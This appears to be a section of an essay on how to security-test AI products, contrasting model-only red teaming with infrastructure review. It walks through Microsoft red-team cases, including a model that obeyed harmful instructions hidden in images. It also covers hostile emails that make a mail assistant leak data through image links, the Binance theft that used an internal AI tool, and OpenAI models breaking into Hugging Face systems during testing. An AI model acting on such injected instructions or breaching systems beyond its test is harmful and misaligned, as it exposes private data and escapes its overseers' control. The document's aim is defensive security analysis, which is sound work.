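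Events since 2024 have strengthened the case for testing models by themselves. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models that find software flaws automatically added little risk, though they recommended red teaming models as an early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do. By the end of 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could take over the hardest network in AISI's tests. Every organisation with a network needs to know that, whichever product contains the model.

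They also predicted that developers would have little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities, because a developer who found one could not prevent its misuse and would have to admit releasing the model anyway. OpenAI has since published a "Critical" rating for its own model, so developers have not always acted on this incentive.

### What Microsoft's red team found

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 AI products, some of them models and others complete applications. Two of the cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe show how reviewing only one part of a system can go wrong.

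In the first case, an application that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. The testers uploaded a specially made playlist file that caused the service to send requests to addresses inside its own network, which an outsider could not reach directly. The replies revealed details of internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The flaw did not involve the model, so testing the model alone, however thoroughly, would have missed it.

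The second case involved a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused written requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers put the same instructions in an image. The server worked as intended, so a review of the infrastructure would not have found this weakness.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that attacks developed against a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's filters and databases will probably miss important flaws. They chose their five case studies to illustrate these lessons and do not report how many flaws each kind of review would have missed. The cases are good evidence that both kinds of review miss flaws, but not of which kind misses more.

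The same experience supports using separate methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that ordinary flaws are usually reproducible and easy to rate. With harmful answers, testers often do not know how likely the answer is to recur or why the model gave it, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. The team still uses one form for every case, which records the system, the person involved (who can be a criminal or an ordinary user doing nothing wrong), the method, the weakness and the impact.

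### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation. *Binance* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), which carries a Reuters report, and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) both give the exchange's own account of the attack.

| Date | What the attackers did |
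|---|---|
| June | Got an engineer to download a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets |
| September | Interviewed a second engineer for a job at an invented company and sent a coding test that contained malware |
| 20 October | Used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems |
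| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers |

The attackers emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and were still taking others almost four hours later. Binance reported that about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026) that the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. The rest used familiar techniques, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model," he said.

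A review of only Binance's AI models would have missed nearly all of this. A conventional review could have caught most of the steps, but it would have missed one of the routes to the wallet developers if it had excluded the AI tool because another team was responsible for it.

It is unclear from the accounts what the attackers did with the tool. If they used it as the engineer could have, the main failure was that it had too much access. If they manipulated it with hostile text, the model's behaviour also mattered. Either way, Binance would have benefited from asking what an intruder on an engineer's computer could do with the tool. An integrated review might still not have prevented the theft, because attackers who had spent five months on the operation might have found another way in.

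### Network controls as an answer to model behaviour

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI changed its infrastructure as well as its work on the models. Outlook Business reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had strengthened isolation and network controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a single defence with four layers: training models to behave well, containing them, blocking dangerous use and monitoring what they do.

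In this case, a finding about the model's behaviour led to a change in the network. The people who design the isolation need to know what the model can do, because a barrier that contains a weak model may not contain a strong one. This is a reason to consider the results together, but it does not mean the same people have to test both the model and the infrastructure.

Together, the arguments for and against separation make a good case for using different specialists and methods within a shared scope, and for judging the results jointly. Three approaches try to do this.

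### Separate tests with a joint rating

Under this approach, specialists test the infrastructure and the model separately, and one panel rates everything they find. Google does something similar with reports from outsiders. Its 2025 programme put rewards for abuse and security problems in a single table, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. One panel reviews the reports and pays the highest reward that either category allows.

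Choosing the higher of two ratings works for a single report that fits both categories. It does not help when two minor findings are dangerous together, so the panel also has to consider combinations.

Suppose the server team finds that the mail assistant's link filter misses one in ten ways of writing an image address, and the model team finds that 1% of hostile emails make the assistant add text from other messages to its answer. An attacker who has practised on the same product will always use an address that gets past the filter, so 1% of their emails will get data out. If they send 100 independent emails, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Multiplying the two teams' rates would wrongly put the success rate at 0.1% per email and the chance of at least one success at about 10%.

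Checking every combination of model and infrastructure findings takes too long. With 12 findings about the model and 15 about the infrastructure, there are 180 pairs, and longer chains add more. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm an attacker could cause and working backwards. For the mail assistant, the panel could start with "a contract reaches an outsider" and ask which findings could contribute to that.

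### The model as an untrusted component

nccdavid proposes designing the application as if the model itself were a potential attacker. The model should not get access to anything that the company would not give an attacker, and ordinary software should check its output before using it. Detectors and a second model that watches the first can add protection, but the design should not depend on them. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a similar assumption. Given untrusted input, a model may produce any output, and if the input also contains private information, the output may contain that too.

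A reviewer can state the requirement precisely. For every output o that the model could produce,

actions(o) ⊆ permissions(s)

where s is the least trusted person whose text the model has read. In plain words, nothing the model writes may cause the software to do something that this person would not be allowed to do. David C's advice to drop the model's privileges follows the same rule.

This has a large practical advantage because the reviewer can examine the software around the model without knowing whether hostile emails succeed 1% or 20% of the time. The result also stays valid when the provider replaces the model, as long as the surrounding software and permissions stay the same.

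The rule, like David C's advice, blocks some useful work. It also does little to prevent harm that involves no forbidden action. For example, an employee may read an invented date and pay late, or have the assistant write a fraudulent reminder that the employee is allowed to send.

### Integrated frameworks

An integrated framework puts all the risks in one scheme. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques and 112 more specific methods, along with 25 categories of harmful content and safety problems. It also covers the supply chain. One of the 19 goals is to intercept or alter communications, which includes tampering with tool calls, so the scheme covers hostile relays.

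They combine security and safety because attackers do. An attacker might use one prompt injection both to get past a content filter and to steal training data. They also include accountability in their definition of AI security, because people need to be able to trace and control what agents do on their behalf.

A shared list helps teams use the same names and notice gaps, but someone still has to run the tests. With so many entries, a company may also tick off each one without asking how they combine. Chang and colleagues compare their framework with four alternatives on seven points, giving their own a "yes" on all seven and none of the others more than one. Cisco sells security products, so a buyer should treat this comparison as a vendor's view of its own work.

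### The mail assistant under each approach

The table applies the three approaches to problems that the mail assistant could have.

| Problem | Separate tests, joint rating | Untrusted component | Integrated framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program that opens attachments is out of date | The infrastructure team finds it | Missed, because the approach concerns the model | Found if someone tests the supply chain |
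| The assistant's account can open the salary folder | Found if one team is responsible for the application | Found | Found if someone tests permissions |
| A hostile email sends out a contract through an image address | Found if the panel combines the findings | Found without measuring the model | Found if testers link the entries |
| Packet sizes reveal the subject of a question | Found if someone records streamed answers | Missed | Listed as interception, but someone has to measure it |
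| The assistant invents a payment date | The model team finds it | Missed if an employee acts on the date | Found if testers ask ordinary questions |
| An employee has it write fraudulent reminders | The model team finds it | Missed | Found if someone tests for misuse |

None of the approaches covers everything, but the company can combine them without much extra work. It should start by treating the model as untrusted, because this determines what the assistant may do and can prevent the most damaging failures. The assistant would search with the employee's own permissions, and the answer window would load no external content. After reading an outsider's email, the assistant could write a draft but not send it. A reviewer can check these limits before anyone tests the model.

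The infrastructure team then examines the connection, the servers and the attachment program. It also records some streamed answers to see what their sizes reveal. The model team asks the model ordinary questions about payment dates, sends hostile emails and tries to get it to write fraudulent reminders. If the provider has published test results for the model, this team can concentrate on what is specific to the company, such as its invoices and the tools it has connected.

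Both teams bring their findings to one meeting, where they start from a few outcomes the company wants to avoid: a contract leaks, a salary becomes known, a supplier gets paid late, or a customer loses money to fraud. For each outcome, they look for any route to it through the layers and name the person who has to close that route. At the end, they can use an integrated list to check for any kind of risk they have missed.

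Suppose the model team reports that the assistant gave the wrong date for 3 of 200 invoices, and the infrastructure team reports no faults in the accounting system. The risk is easy to miss when the two reports are read separately. The assistant enters dates directly into the system and the company receives 2,000 invoices a month, so at the same error rate about 30 would get a wrong date every month. The company can require the assistant to quote the line containing the date and have an employee confirm it before the entry goes through. A busy employee will still miss some wrong dates, so the accounts department should also compare its payment dates with suppliers' statements.
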